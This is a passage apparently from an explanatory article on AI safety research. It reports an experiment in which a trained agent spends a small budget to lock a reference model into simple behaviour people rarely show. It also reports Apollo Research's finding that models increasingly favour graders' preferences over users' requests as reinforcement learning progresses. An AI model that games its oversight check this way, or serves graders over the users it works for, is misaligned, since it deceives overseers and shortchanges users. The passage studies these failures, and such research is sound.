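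The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a trained agent can use a small budget to lock a model into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It didn't test deference, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no real system matches their ideal imitator. They propose a more cautious reference model that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of human behaviour assigns it, and asks for help when the explanations disagree. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build one.

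An auditor would learn more about deference by testing it directly at successive checkpoints. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour graders' preferences over users' requests as reinforcement learning progresses.
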